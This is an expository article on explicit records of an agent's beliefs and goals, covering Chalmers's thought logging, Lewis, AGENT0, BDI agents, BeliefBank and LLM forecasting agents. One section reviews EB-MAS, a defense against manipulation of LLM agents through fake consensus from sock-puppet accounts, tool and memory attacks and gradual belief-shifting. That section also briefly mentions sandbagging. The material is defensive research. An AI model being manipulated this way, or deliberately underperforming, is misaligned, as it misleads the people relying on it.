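# Recording an agent's beliefs and goals explicitly, and choosing which implied attitudes to record

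## What an attitude log is and what an entry contains

An attitude log is an explicit record, over time, of what an agent believes, what it wants and what it has committed itself to. The agent may be a person, an animal or a computer program. Some programs keep their own log and consult it to choose their actions. For other agents, an observer would have to write the log from outside. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) proposed that researchers build systems to write such logs for AI models, a task he called thought logging.

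A log consists of entries, and the core of each entry is an attitude paired with a proposition. The terms "attitude" and "proposition" come from the philosophy of mind.

### Propositions and attitudes

A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses, and it can be true or false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of "snow is white" and the German "Schnee ist weiss", which express the same proposition. A log containing both sentences would record the same belief twice.

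A propositional attitude, or attitude for short, is a state, such as a belief, desire or intention, that is directed at a proposition. The standard report of an attitude contains a subject, an attitude, and a "that" clause giving the proposition, as in "Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life." Someone else may fear that it does, and a third person may simply believe it.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs from desires by their "direction of fit": a belief is supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Someone who believes there is milk in the fridge when there is none has made a mistake, but someone who wants milk when there is none has not, and may go to the shop. A false belief in a log is therefore a fault of some kind, while an unsatisfied desire is ordinary and is often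 why the agent acts.

Both attitudes come in degrees. Credence is degree of belief, expressed as a probability from 0 (certainty that the proposition is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). Someone with credence 0.25 that it will rain today puts the chance at one in four. Philosophers have long disputed whether plain belief is just a high credence or a separate state, and Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, describe the question as still open. The designer of a log therefore has to decide whether to record a number, a plain "believes", or both.

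Utility expresses degree of desire as a number. A person who prefers tea to coffee assigns tea the higher utility. But as Chalmers points out, degree of desire has no obvious absolute scale, and nothing about the tea drinker determines whether the utilities should be 2 and 1 or 200 and 100.

### Inactive and implicit attitudes

An attitude is occurrent while it is active, and dispositional when it is held but inactive. In Mandelbaum and Ballarini's example, Eve watches a sparrow take a dust bath and thinks that birds are cute. When her mind moves to other things, she still believes this, but the belief is now dispositional. A sleeper's belief that Paris is the capital of France is also dispositional. Chalmers suggests that in a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, the values that the network's units take as it processes a particular input. Dispositional attitudes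 would be in the weights, the connection strengths that persist from one input to the next.

An explicit belief is one that the agent actually stores or actively holds. An implicit belief is a proposition that follows from the explicit ones, whether or not the agent has drawn it. Most people have never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, yet they would deny it at once if asked. Mandelbaum and Ballarini reserve "implicit" for conclusions that are easy to derive, as this one is. Logicians often drop that restriction, so that a theorem nobody has proved is an implicit belief of anyone who accepts the axioms. (Social psychologists use "implicit belief" for something else again, usually a prejudice at odds with what the person consciously endorses.)

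The sleeper's belief about Paris is dispositional but explicit, because it is stored in memory. The belief about Ronald McDonald was in no one's memory until the question came up. Both can be called "dispositional", which makes them easy to confuse. Chalmers fails to separate them when he remarks that a system that believes *p* arguably also believes "*p* or *q*" for every *q*. This would make a full log impossible, so he suggests ways to shorten it.

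### Chalmers's thought log

Interpretability is the practice of explaining what AI systems are doing in terms that people can understand. Chalmers wants a branch of it that deals with attitudes, and thought logging is the concrete challenge he sets for that branch. A thought-logging system would take as input a specification of the algorithmic facts about another AI system, perhaps with relevant facts about the environment. For a neural network, the algorithmic facts include the structure, weights, activations, inputs, outputs and history. The thought-logging system would then output a list of the AI system's current and ongoing attitudes. Chalmers says that no broad and reliable technique yet exists for producing such a list from these facts.

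He illustrates the output with a very simple log for a system playing chess, where "Qf8" means moving the queen to the square f8:

| Line | Type | Credence | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | not given | I win this game of chess |
| 2 | Judgment | 0.8 | If I move Qf8, I will win |
| 3 | Goal | not given | I move Qf8 |
| 4 | Action | not given | I move Qf8 |

The fourth line reports an event, not an attitude, but it helps a reader check the other three. Chalmers holds that, other things being equal, an agent that wants something will do what it believes will bring that thing about, and that this is plausibly part of what believing and wanting are. A reader can therefore predict the fourth line from the first three. If lines like the first three were repeatedly followed by a quite different action, the reader would have reason to doubt the log.

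A list of the concepts active in a system is not enough to identify its attitudes. Chalmers points out that the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active in a system representing "kill humans" and in one representing "don't kill humans". Word order raises the same difficulty. In a discussion of how thoughts are structured, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the pair "Mengzi repudiated Gaozi" and "Gaozi repudiated Mengzi", which share every concept but differ in who repudiated whom.

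An entry needs the attitude as well as the full proposition. For example, a system may represent that members of some demographic group are often denied loans. As a belief, this may be an accurate observation about banks, but as a goal, it means the system is trying to discriminate. It could also be a supposition that the system adopts only for the length of an "if … then" argument. Without the "Type" column, the third and fourth lines of the chess log would be identical, and the first could be mistaken for a confident prediction.

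Chalmers would also like to extend the log in two ways. *Reason logging* would link earlier attitudes to later ones they played a substantial part in forming. In the chess log, line 3 would point back to lines 1 and 2. Without these links, readers tend to infer them and could be wrong. For example, a program might have copied Qf8 from a stored game, with the judgment in line 2 playing no part. *Mechanism logging* would identify the internal mechanisms responsible for an attitude, such as the part of a network that produced the 0.8. Chalmers expects reasons to be most useful to ordinary readers and mechanisms to scientists. He also mentions consciousness logging, which he thinks is harder because it may need a scientific theory of how physical states give rise to conscious ones.

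### Lewis's format for an entry

For a fuller entry, Chalmers turns to *Radical Interpretation* (1974), in which the philosopher David Lewis posed the problem of working out what a man called Karl believes, desires and means from only the complete physical facts about him, including his physical history. Lewis wanted to know how the physical facts settle the mental ones, and did not intend the problem as a practical task. Chalmers observes that it is closer to a practical task for AI systems, because researchers can know nearly all the algorithmic facts about them.

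Each of Lewis's entries lists the person, the attitude (belief or desire), its degree, the time, a sentence, and the context in which that sentence expresses the proposition believed or desired. The sentence may be in the interpreter's language or in Karl's. Chalmers's chess log gives no times or contexts, but with illustrative ones added, line 2 might look as follows in this format.

| Field | Entry |
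|---|---|
| Who | the chess program |
| Attitude | believes |
| Degree | 0.8 |
| Time | just before its 31st move |
| Sentence | "If I move Qf8, I will win" (English) |
| Context | the program as speaker, in the current game and position |

An entry includes the time because attitudes change. One move later the program may give the same sentence a credence of 0.1, and without times the two entries would conflict. The context specifies who "I" refers to and which game is meant. Lewis wanted two lists, one in Karl's language and one in ours. For a chess program, the list in its own language might consist of move codes with estimated winning chances. Chalmers adds that some of a system's propositions may be expressible in neither language, in which case the log would need new notation.

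Degrees of desire take more care, because Lewis lets the interpreter choose the zero and the unit arbitrarily. An entry such as "desires to degree 10 that it wins" is uninformative until the log also gives figures for other outcomes. Suppose the interpreter sets a loss at 0 and a win at 1, and finds that the program values a draw at 0.5. Suppose also that the program gives Qf8 a 0.8 chance of winning and a 0.2 chance of losing, while another move guarantees a draw. The expected utility of Qf8 is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, against 0.5 for the draw, so the program should play Qf8. If the interpreter had put the draw at 0.9, the same calculation would favor the draw. Under Lewis's Rationalization Principle, one of his constraints on interpretation, the attitudes ascribed to Karl should give what he actually does the highest expected utility among his options, or at least tie it for highest.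 So if the program played Qf8, an interpreter who had put the draw at 0.9 would, all else equal, have to revise either that figure or the 0.8.

Lewis considered only belief and desire because he hoped to analyze every other attitude as some pattern of those two. He allowed that any attitude that couldn't be analyzed this way should be included too. Chalmers is open to recording further attitudes. One candidate is line 3 of the chess log, which reads more like an intention than a desire.

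Nine years later Lewis made two amendments that affect what an entry can contain, the first of which concerns the word "I". In Lewis (1983), *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Karl believes that he himself is a fool and that Karl is not, so he concludes that he is not Karl. Replacing "I" with "Karl" would therefore change the belief. Lewis concluded that a first-person sentence in the log should stand for a property the subject takes himself to have, such as being a fool, and that such attitudes are therefore not strictly propositional. Every line of the chess log contains "I". If the program is playing White, "I win" and "White wins" will guide it equally well until it loses track of which side it is on.

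Lewis's other amendment was to limit entries to what is "in the head". Suppose Pierre has heard of a pretty city called Londres. The city is London, so in everyday speech we can truly say that Pierre believes London is pretty. If the name had referred to Bristol instead, everything in Pierre's head would be the same, but the everyday report would be false. Lewis leaves such reports out of the log because he wants to record the belief that governs behavior. Chalmers is more permissive and lets an interpreter take facts about the environment as part of the input when they are available. Otherwise, the interpreter can use descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" in place of "water".

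### Logs that agents act from and logs that observers write

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary robot that stores a sentence in machine language meaning that the chemical formula for water is H2O. When someone asks what water is made of, the robot retrieves the sentence and uses it to answer. This is a log that an agent acts from. On the view this example illustrates, a stored sentence records a belief only if the robot can use it to draw conclusions and choose means to ends, so a file that the robot never opens would record none of its beliefs.

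An observer writes the other kind of log. The philosopher Daniel Dennett holds that a sufficiently sophisticated chess machine has beliefs and desires if attributing them is a simple and reasonably accurate way to predict its play. An opponent may say that the machine wants to defend its queen and believes that the opponent will not give up a rook for a pawn. The machine need not contain anything that corresponds to either attribution. Chalmers's thought log would also be written by an observer, but one who used the system's internals as well as its behavior.

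The difference matters most when an entry is wrong. Suppose the robot's own store gives the formula for water as H3O, so the robot answers "H3O" when asked. The entry is false about water but accurate about what the robot believes, because the robot holds that belief by having the entry and using it, and correcting the entry would change both the belief and the answer.

Suppose an observer writes, "The robot believes that the formula is H3O." If the robot stores H3O, the entry is accurate even though the belief is false, and it should stay in the log because anyone predicting the robot's answers will need it. If the robot stores H2O, only the observer is mistaken. Editing the log does not change the robot. The robot does not explicitly believe a sentence that is missing from the store it acts from, but a sentence may be missing from the observer's log only because the observer didn't look.

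An observer's entry may be correct partly because of facts outside the individual under study, as Lewis's postscripts show. His example is a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state counts as having the number 6099241494 in register 17. One defective unit can enter that state without the state playing its usual role. Lewis says that the unit still has the number in the register, because that is what the state amounts to in calculators of its kind. An observer who examined only the faulty unit would have no reason to write the entry. Lewis also accepts that several schemes of interpretation may fit equally well and disagree. The observer can then record only what they agree on, which leaves gaps, or everything that any of them assigns, which may fill the log with contradictions that the agent never had.

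### Whether machines have attitudes to record

A critic may object that machines have no minds, and so have no beliefs to record. Mandelbaum and Ballarini report that much of the classic literature counted thermostats and chess computers as believers only if belief is just a pattern of dispositions. They think large language models give reason to question that verdict, since a system that represents the world in a complex enough way might have beliefs under other theories too.

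Chalmers's reply does not depend on the outcome of that debate, because he proposes *generalized* propositional attitudes, defined so that having them does not require a mind. A thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70, so a log for it would need two lines. Generalized attitudes also include representations that are not much like sentences, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places. An unreliable system can have them too. When a language model's answer to a question varies with the wording, Chalmers suggests that the model makes different judgments at different times and has no stable belief on the matter. A dated log can record those judgments without attributing a belief to the model.

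More recently, Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, has described language models as having "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system quasi-believes something if its behavior can be interpreted as believing it, whether or not the system really believes anything. The software engineer and blogger Benjamin Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, finds this too generous, because by the same standard ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that mostly turned its users' remarks back into questions, could have a quasi-desire to know more about the person typing. Congdon thinks language models differ from ELIZA in more than degree, and that philosophers will eventually have to determine which systems have real beliefs and desires.

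They may well have to, but in the meantime we can still keep a log meant to predict and explain behavior. The ELIZA case does show that an entry can be of little use, since "wants to know more about the user" lets us predict that ELIZA will ask another question and almost nothing else.

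## Systems that keep a record of their own beliefs, goals and commitments

Programs acted on records of their own beliefs and goals more than thirty years before Chalmers proposed thought logging. In the early 1990s, programmers designed these records and the rules for using them by hand. Language models later made it possible to build capable agents without an explicit record of beliefs, and some researchers have since added one to such agents.

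### AGENT0

In *Agent-oriented programming*, Shoham (1993) proposed that programmers write software in terms of what each program believes, what it can do and what it has promised. He defined an agent as anything whose state one chooses to view in this way. By that definition, even a light switch could be an agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham accepted this but said the description doesn't help us, because we already understand switches. Before calling part of a machine a "belief", he wanted a precise theory of belief and a demonstration that the part obeys it. He also wanted the theory to be of real use in analyzing or designing the machine.

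His programming language, AGENT0, gives each agent three databases. One holds beliefs as dated facts, such as "Smith is an employee of Acme" at a certain time. Another holds commitments, each with an action and the agent to whom it is owed. The third lists the actions the agent can perform and the conditions for performing each one. AGENT0 has no database of desires. A decision is a commitment the agent makes to itself, which it can cancel when it likes. The agent must normally keep a commitment to another agent unless that agent releases it or it becomes unable to do so.

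At regular intervals, which might be ten milliseconds or an hour, the agent reads its new messages, updates its beliefs and commitments, and then carries out every commitment that is due. The programmer writes rules for taking on commitments, and the agent's stored commitments determine its actions.

Shoham's example is an airline's booking agent, which treats a reservation as a commitment to issue a boarding pass. On March 1, a passenger, Smith, asks for a seat on the 10:00 flight on April 18. The agent accepts if it believes that seats remain and has not already promised Smith a pass for another flight at that time. It then records a commitment to Smith to issue the pass an hour before departure if he is present, and a commitment to itself to reduce the count of free seats by one. At 9:00 on April 18, Smith reports that he is present, and the agent issues the pass only because the first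 commitment is still in its database.

The belief database accepts only single facts and their negations, so it cannot hold a sentence containing "and" or "or", or a belief about another agent's beliefs. Shoham imposed this limit so that an agent could check each new fact against its old ones before storing it. For unrestricted sentences, that check ranges from impractically slow to impossible in principle. With single facts, the agent only has to look for the opposite fact, which takes time at most proportional to the size of the database. If the agent finds the opposite fact, it replaces that fact with the new one. Shoham called these agents "completely gullible", since they believe whatever anyone tells them. An agent that hears a false report of a canceled flight will believe it until another message contradicts it.

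### The belief-desire-intention interpreter

In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) described agents that store beliefs, desires and intentions (BDI). They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who held that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires, although Lewis had hoped they could be.

Rao and Georgeff argue for storing intentions on practical grounds. A program that manages aircraft on their way to an airport can store its chosen plan as an intention, keep to it, and reconsider only when something important changes. If it instead repeated its whole decision whenever the wind changed, the wind might change again during the calculation. An aircraft might miss its landing time if the program never reconsidered its first plan.

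The interpreter, the program that runs such an agent, repeats a fixed cycle. In the illustration below, an agent responsible for one flight expects it to arrive at 18:57 and has just received an assigned landing time of 19:00.

| Step | What the interpreter does | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Generate options | Reads the queue of events and lists possible courses of action | Slow the aircraft down, or lengthen its path |
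| 2. Deliberate | Selects among the options | Slow down |
| 3. Update intentions | Adds the selection to the stored intentions | "Slow down" becomes an intention |
| 4. Execute | Performs an intended action if one is due now | Sends the speed instruction |
| 5. Get new events | Adds outside events to the queue | A radar report changes the expected arrival to 19:00 |
| 6. Drop successes | Removes desires and intentions that the agent has achieved | Removes "slow down" and the desire to lose three minutes |
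| 7. Drop impossibilities | Removes desires and intentions that the agent can no longer achieve | Nothing to remove |

If a strong tailwind had made 19:00 impossible, the agent would have dropped the intention in step 7 and could have looked for another option in the next cycle.

The designer decides how readily an agent drops its intentions. A "blindly committed" agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A "single-minded" agent drops commitments when its beliefs change, and an "open-minded" one also drops them when its desires change. Rao and Georgeff's air-traffic system, OASIS, was being tested at Sydney airport on live radar data, with up to seventy or eighty agents running at once. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded. It kept to its sequence until it believed that every aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed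 that the next one could make its assigned time. A change in the wind did not make it start again if it still believed that the next aircraft could land on time.

Rao and Georgeff also report that programmers could change the pilots' tactics in an air-combat simulator in less than a day after BDI-style plans replaced Fortran rules. Such changes had previously taken two months. The comparison does not separate the benefit of stored attitudes from that of a more convenient programming language.

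The idealized version of Rao and Georgeff's design has a serious problem because each of its three stores is logically closed, meaning that it contains everything its contents entail. (Whether an agent's goals should include all their consequences is a separate dispute.) Rao and Georgeff acknowledge that the proof procedures this requires are not computable. Even an ordinary theorem prover could take an unlimited time to reach an answer, but decisions about an aircraft on approach have to be made within a limited time.

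Their practical version therefore stores only beliefs about the current state of the world, as simple facts with no "or" and no "if … then". It keeps practical knowledge in a library of plans, each with a triggering event, a precondition and a list of actions or subgoals. Both this system and AGENT0 leave most implied beliefs out of the store. An aircraft agent can act on something that follows from two stored facts only if a programmer has written a plan that combines them. Neither system could record the belief that one of two runways is closed without recording which one.

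### Giving a language model a store

Older knowledge-based systems let a user "tell" them a fact, which they stored, and "ask" them a question, which they answered by reasoning from the stored facts. Bădică, Bădică and colleagues (2025), in *Contemporary Agent Technology*, point out that a language model has no real equivalent of "tell". If a user tells a model that Costin Bădică is the new chief executive of Google, the model can use the claim for the rest of the session, but the next user will get the old answer. Further training can change what the model has learned, but it is expensive and alters much more than one fact. Adding a separate store of facts, which the system checks before answering, makes "tell" possible again.

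*BeliefBank* (Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues, 2021) added such a store to Macaw, a question-answering model. Each entry has a sentence, a label of true or false, and a weight between 0 and 1 taken from the model's confidence in its answer. One entry might be "a poodle is a dog", true, 0.9. The system also has constraints linking the sentences, each with a penalty for breaking it. For example, anything that is a dog should have a tail, so labelling "a poodle is a dog" true and "a poodle has a tail" false might incur a penalty of 0.8.

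A solver then looks for the set of labels with the lowest total penalty. Changing one of the model's answers adds the model's confidence in that answer to the total, and leaving a constraint broken adds the constraint's penalty. Suppose the model answers that a swallow is a bird, with confidence 0.9, and also that it is a fish, with confidence 0.6. Two constraints, each with a penalty of 1, rule out being both. Keeping both answers gives a total of 2, rejecting "bird" gives 0.9 and rejecting "fish" gives 0.6, so the solver rejects "fish". (In the real system, a scaling factor first adjusts the confidences so that neither they nor the penalties dominate.) If the confidences had been reversed, the solver would have kept "fish" and rejected "bird", and the store would have been just as consistent.

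The stored beliefs also affect how the system answers later questions. When it asks the model something new about swallows, it includes three stored beliefs as reminders. In one version, it picks the beliefs that would clash most strongly with either possible answer. The model said that swallows have gills when asked without reminders, but said they don't after being reminded that swallows are not fish. The model itself had not changed and would still make the mistake without the reminder, so only the system as a whole holds the corrected belief.

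Kassner and colleagues tested the system on 12,525 facts about 85 animals and plants, with 2,612 constraints. They measured consistency as the share of applicable constraints that the store satisfied. If the store marks the "if" part of ten constraints as true, but the "then" part of only seven of those, its consistency is 70%. The solver and the reminders made the answers more consistent and more accurate than the model's own. Earlier attempts to train models to be consistent had improved accuracy slightly or not at all.

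The gain in accuracy might be smaller on facts that people had labeled independently. Kassner and colleagues labeled some facts by hand and derived the other labels from the same constraints that the solver enforces, so making the store obey those constraints tends to bring it closer to the answer key. They also supplied the constraints and the candidate sentences, which a system answering open questions would have to find. In a successor called REFLEX, the language model generates the related statements and the links between them.

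### How common explicit stores are

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers that add machine learning to BDI agents or similar agents. About half use large language models, and 46 deal with how the agent represents its beliefs. Of those 46, about 18 keep beliefs as text and three as knowledge graphs, in which labeled links connect named things. Another 18 represent beliefs as vectors, lists of numbers that nobody can read as propositions. Most of the others use Bayesian networks, which store probabilities and the dependencies between them.

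Readable stores are therefore common in this literature, though far from universal. The survey does not show how common they are among AI agents in general, because Agiollo and Omicini looked for designs that fit the BDI pattern. They also included agents whose designers never mention beliefs, such as language-model agents that keep a written description of their surroundings and use it to plan.

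Only seven of the 98 papers use machine learning to revise beliefs, and most of those turn sensor readings into new beliefs without resolving conflicts with old ones. None uses it to generate options, the first step of Rao and Georgeff's cycle. Agiollo and Omicini suspect that designers do not trust language models with that step because a model might invent options that make no sense. An agent that runs on a language model may still generate options, but it does so within the model's output and leaves no separate record of them.

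### A forecasting agent that writes down its beliefs

In *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, Murphy (2026) tested whether an explicit record helps by running the same agent with and without one. The agent searches the web and estimates the probability of future events. At each of up to ten steps, a language model chooses an action, such as a search, and fills in a structured record called a belief state. The record contains a probability, a confidence level, the main evidence for and against, and the questions still open.

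One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 1, 2025. That January, President Trump had ordered the Gulf of Mexico renamed. In one of five runs, the record developed as follows.

| Step | Probability | Action and main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | No information yet |
| 1 | 0.05 | Search: attempts at renaming usually fail |
| 2 | 0.65 | Page lookup: the order has been signed and Google Maps has changed its label |
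| 3–8 | 0.65 | Several searches, all inconclusive |
| 9 | 0.65 | Search: WorldAtlas uses static map images |
| 10 | 0.28 | Submits the forecast: static sites take one to three years to update |

The website did not make the change in time. According to Murphy, the final drop came from the model combining concerns it already had, without any new search result. The probability on record at step 9, 0.65, was therefore out of date as a summary of the agent's evidence. The other four runs missed the point about static maps, and the average forecast was 0.57.

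For the comparison, Murphy removed the belief state but kept the rest of the loop, including the full history of actions and results. He ran both versions on 400 past questions from the ForecastBench benchmark, averaging five runs per question. The score is the Brier index, 100 × (1 − √*B*), where *B* is the average squared difference between each forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). A perfect forecaster scores 100, and one who always answers 0.5 scores 50.

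| Language model | Without belief state | With belief state | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.16 | 73.16 | +3.00 (1.95 to 4.25) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.26 | 72.25 | +1.99 (1.12 to 3.02) |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.18 | 70.76 | −0.42 (−0.86 to 0.002) |

The record improved the scores of the two Gemini models but made no difference to GPT-5.4's score, which was the highest of the three without the record. Nearly all of the improvement came on questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On questions about data series, such as share prices, Pro gained only 0.67 points and Flash did not improve.

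Murphy does not know why the models differ, but he found a clue in how much the five runs disagreed. On market questions, the typical spread between runs fell by about two-thirds for both Gemini models when they kept a belief state, and rose slightly for GPT-5.4. The record may have kept some models from drifting. It may also have led to better searches, which Murphy could not test. We also cannot tell which part of the record mattered, because he removed the probability, the evidence and the open questions together.

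Murphy also tried having a program calculate the probability from the evidence instead of letting the model choose it. A language model rates from 0 to 10 how typical a search result would be if the answer were yes, and again if it were no. The program adds 0.5 to each rating, takes the logarithm of their ratio, multiplies it by a damping factor and adds the result to the log odds. If the ratings are 8 and 3 and the factor is 0.35, a probability of 0.50 rises to about 0.58. Each change in the log therefore follows from a recorded piece of evidence by a fixed rule. On 80 questions, the best version scored 65.73, against 70.38 when the model wrote down a new probability itself, even though Murphy had chosen the damping factor to suit those questions. The ratings are only a rough substitute for true likelihoods, so the result counts against this way of applying Bayes' rule more than against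 the rule itself.

In AGENT0, the interpreter carries out whatever the commitment database contains. The belief state constrains Murphy's agent less. The language model receives its earlier entries together with everything it has read, and it can give them any amount of weight.

### The Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System

In *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) want systems to record beliefs explicitly as protection against manipulation. One of their examples is an online auction in which a seller controls several accounts that bid and comment. Another agent may see that many participants seem to agree and conclude that the item is scarce, although it has learned nothing new about the item. Li and colleagues use "belief" to mean a commitment that rests on evidence and that the system stores, updates and acts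 on. They do not claim that language models have beliefs as people do.

The Explicit Belief Multi-Agent System (EB-MAS) stores each belief as a graph node with five parts. The example values below, for the belief "this item is scarce", are invented.

| Part | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | How strongly the agent holds the belief | 0.4 |
| Uncertainty | How unsure the agent is about it | 0.5 |
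| Evidence trace | What supports the belief | Comments from three bidders |
| Source reliability | How far the agent trusts the source | 0.3 |
| Vulnerability | How open the belief is to manipulation | 0.8 |

Lewis's entries don't include evidence or sources, because he wanted to record what Karl believes regardless of how Karl came to believe it. The evidence trace serves part of the purpose that Chalmers gives to reason logging.

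At any moment the agent works only with an "active subgraph", the nodes that the current conversation has brought up. The rest of the graph is dormant, much like a person's dispositional beliefs. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker might try to steer the conversation to activate a dormant node with high vulnerability.

New information goes through three stages. First, a language model reads the incoming message and proposes a change to the graph, with references to the supporting evidence. Next, the system checks where the evidence came from and traces each source back to its origin. If the three bidders turn out to be accounts of one seller, their comments no longer count as independent support. Finally, the system decides whether to accept the change, reduce it, hold it for further checks or reject it. The largest change in strength that it will accept is

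*B* = *η* × *Q* × (1 − *u*) × (1 − *r*),

where *η* sets the overall scale, *Q* is the quality of the verified evidence, *u* is the agent's uncertainty, and *r* is how far the message relies on pressure such as urgency or repetition.

Suppose the bidders' comments lead the model to propose raising the strength from 0.4 to 0.8. With *η* = 1, *Q* = 0.3, *u* = 0.5 and *r* = 0.8, the change is limited to 0.03, so the strength rises only to 0.43. If the evidence were instead a signed stock list from the warehouse, with *Q* = 0.9 and *r* = 0.1, the limit would be 0.405 and the system would allow the full increase of 0.4. The system also keeps a history for each belief, so it can detect a series of small increases that together exceed what the evidence supports.

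Under the formula, the more uncertain the agent is, the less it may change its mind. This is odd, because an agent that knows little about a topic would normally have the most to learn from good evidence. Setting *η* high would compensate, but it would also loosen the limit on beliefs the agent already holds with confidence.

Li and colleagues built a prototype and tested it with Qwen3-VL-32B on 1,013 deceptive requests involving images. A second language model judged whether each response was unsafe. They also counted how often each defense blocked harmless cases, initially using 100 such cases.

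| Defense | Unsafe responses | Harmless cases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.92% | 0% |
| Keyword filter | 38.01% | 11% |
| Language model that assesses belief updates, without the graph | 3.65% | 25% |
| EB-MAS | 8.19% | 1% |

On a larger set of 1,013 harmless cases, EB-MAS blocked 2.47%. The language model on its own let fewer unsafe responses through but blocked a quarter of the harmless cases. When Li and colleagues made EB-MAS stricter, it did better than the language model alone on both measures, with 1.78% unsafe responses and 18.74% of harmless cases blocked. At the most lenient setting they tried, it blocked no harmless cases and stopped no attacks. These percentages depend on the judge. A different model used as a check agreed with the judge in about 82% of cases overall, but in only 55% of those involving sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

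These figures do not isolate the effect of an explicit store, because the prototype builds a new graph for each response it examines and does not rely on beliefs kept from earlier. The test covers only a filter that scores evidence and pressure. In a separate test of 400 attacks on an agent's tools and memory, EB-MAS cut the rate at which the agent selected the attacker's tool from 6.5% to zero. But a simple list of trusted tools did the same, and neither defense blocked any legitimate tool.

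In a further experiment, Li and colleagues gave a GPT-4o mini agent 240 four-round attacks, which used methods such as repeating a claim from one hidden origin or gradually shifting its meaning. On its own, the agent accepted 74 unsafe updates. A list of verified sources reduced this to 24, a trained classifier of sources to 20 and the full EB-MAS to none. EB-MAS also let through all 219 harmless updates that the agent had approved. When the researchers removed both the check that traces sources to a common origin and the check that adds up past changes, the number of unsafe updates accepted returned to 74.

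Both checks need a memory of where claims came from and how beliefs have changed, so the experiment is good evidence that such a memory can be useful. It does not show that the memory has to be a graph of five-part beliefs. Testing this would mean running the same checks on a plain transcript of the earlier rounds and comparing the results. The attacks were also the kinds that the checks are meant to catch, and an attacker who knew about the checks might choose a different method.

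The simulations that Li and colleagues report deserve much less weight. EB-MAS protects a simulated investor from an assistant that presents risk as a mark of visionary leadership, and simulated players of the party game Werewolf from a wolf who wins trust by betraying a partner. But the simulations involved no AI agents. They used assumed random processes for the initial beliefs and incoming signals, and were run with and without evidence-based limits on belief changes. An attack that works by changing beliefs without evidence is bound to do worse once a rule restricts such changes.

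### The bottleneck objection

A written store can leave out something the agent later needs, and a mistake in it can affect every later decision. Li and colleagues accept that in short or harmless tasks, an extra layer of beliefs may be brittle and accumulate errors. If a language model can already reason well from its full input, making it work from a summary may lose information without any benefit.

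Murphy tested how much his agent loses when it can't see its full search history. One version kept that history. The other saw only the original question, its latest belief state, and its last action and result, so anything learned earlier had to be recorded in the belief state to remain available. He ran each version twice on 100 new questions, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the 92 questions that both versions completed, the agent scored 72.72 with the full history and 75.12 without it. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.17 to 4.36, so we can't conclude that removing the history helped, but a large loss looks unlikely. The version without the history was also slightly more reliable, submitting a forecast in 199 of 200 runs, compared with 191 for the other version.

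This may be partly because a full history has drawbacks. Murphy mentions "context rot", the problems that build up as an agent's context fills with old search results. In his trials of explicit Bayesian updating, replacing each search result with a summary about a ninth as long barely changed the score.

But these tasks last ten steps at most, and the agent can repeat a search if it has forgotten something. An agent that works on a project for weeks may need a detail that seemed unimportant when it wrote the entry, and by then the source may be gone. The store's language also limits what it can record. AGENT0's language has no "or", so it could not record that one or the other of two flights is full, however good its summaries were.

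There is less evidence on accumulated errors. In the WorldAtlas run, the agent kept a probability of 0.65 from step 2 to step 9 and corrected it only as it submitted its forecast. BeliefBank could spread an error, because its reminders come from the store and may be false. If the store contained "a swallow is a fish", the reminder would encourage the model to say that swallows have gills, and the two false answers would then support each other. The solver can catch the error only if other entries or the constraints count against it. An agent in AGENT0 has no such check, so it keeps a false belief until someone sends it the opposite fact.

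A designer can reduce the risk by storing each belief with its source, as EB-MAS does. When a source proves unreliable, the system can then find the beliefs that came from it, although conclusions the system has since drawn from those beliefs may be harder to find and remove.

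## Writing a log for a system that keeps none

A language model on its own has no store like BeliefBank's, so an observer who wants a log has to work out the entries from the network itself. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token at each layer. None of these numbers is labeled as a belief or as being about Italy.

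Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe two conditions on representation, and evidence for each can help link an activation to a proposition. The information condition requires the activation to vary reliably with the fact it supposedly represents. The use condition requires the model's later processing to depend on the activation in an appropriate way. For example, a pattern that appears whenever the subject of a sentence is plural carries information about grammatical number. If erasing the pattern makes the model write "the keys is", the model was also using it.

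### Causal tracing

Causal tracing starts from a fact the model already gets right. In the best-known study, researchers gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it answered "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" so that the model no longer gave that answer, and restored the original activations at different places to see which ones brought "Paris" back. Apart from the final layer, restoring one middle layer had the largest effect. When researchers retrained that layer to produce "Rome", the model also advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome.

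This evidence concerns use, and Chalmers doubts that it reveals a robust belief. The edited model does not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Similar methods treat "cheese" and "fromage" separately, which suggests that they find links between words. Causal tracing needs a separate set of simulations for each fact, and someone has to propose the fact first, so it can check a suggested entry but cannot discover one. Researchers have used it for belief and knowledge, and Chalmers thinks that prompts such as "My goal is that …" might extend it to goals.

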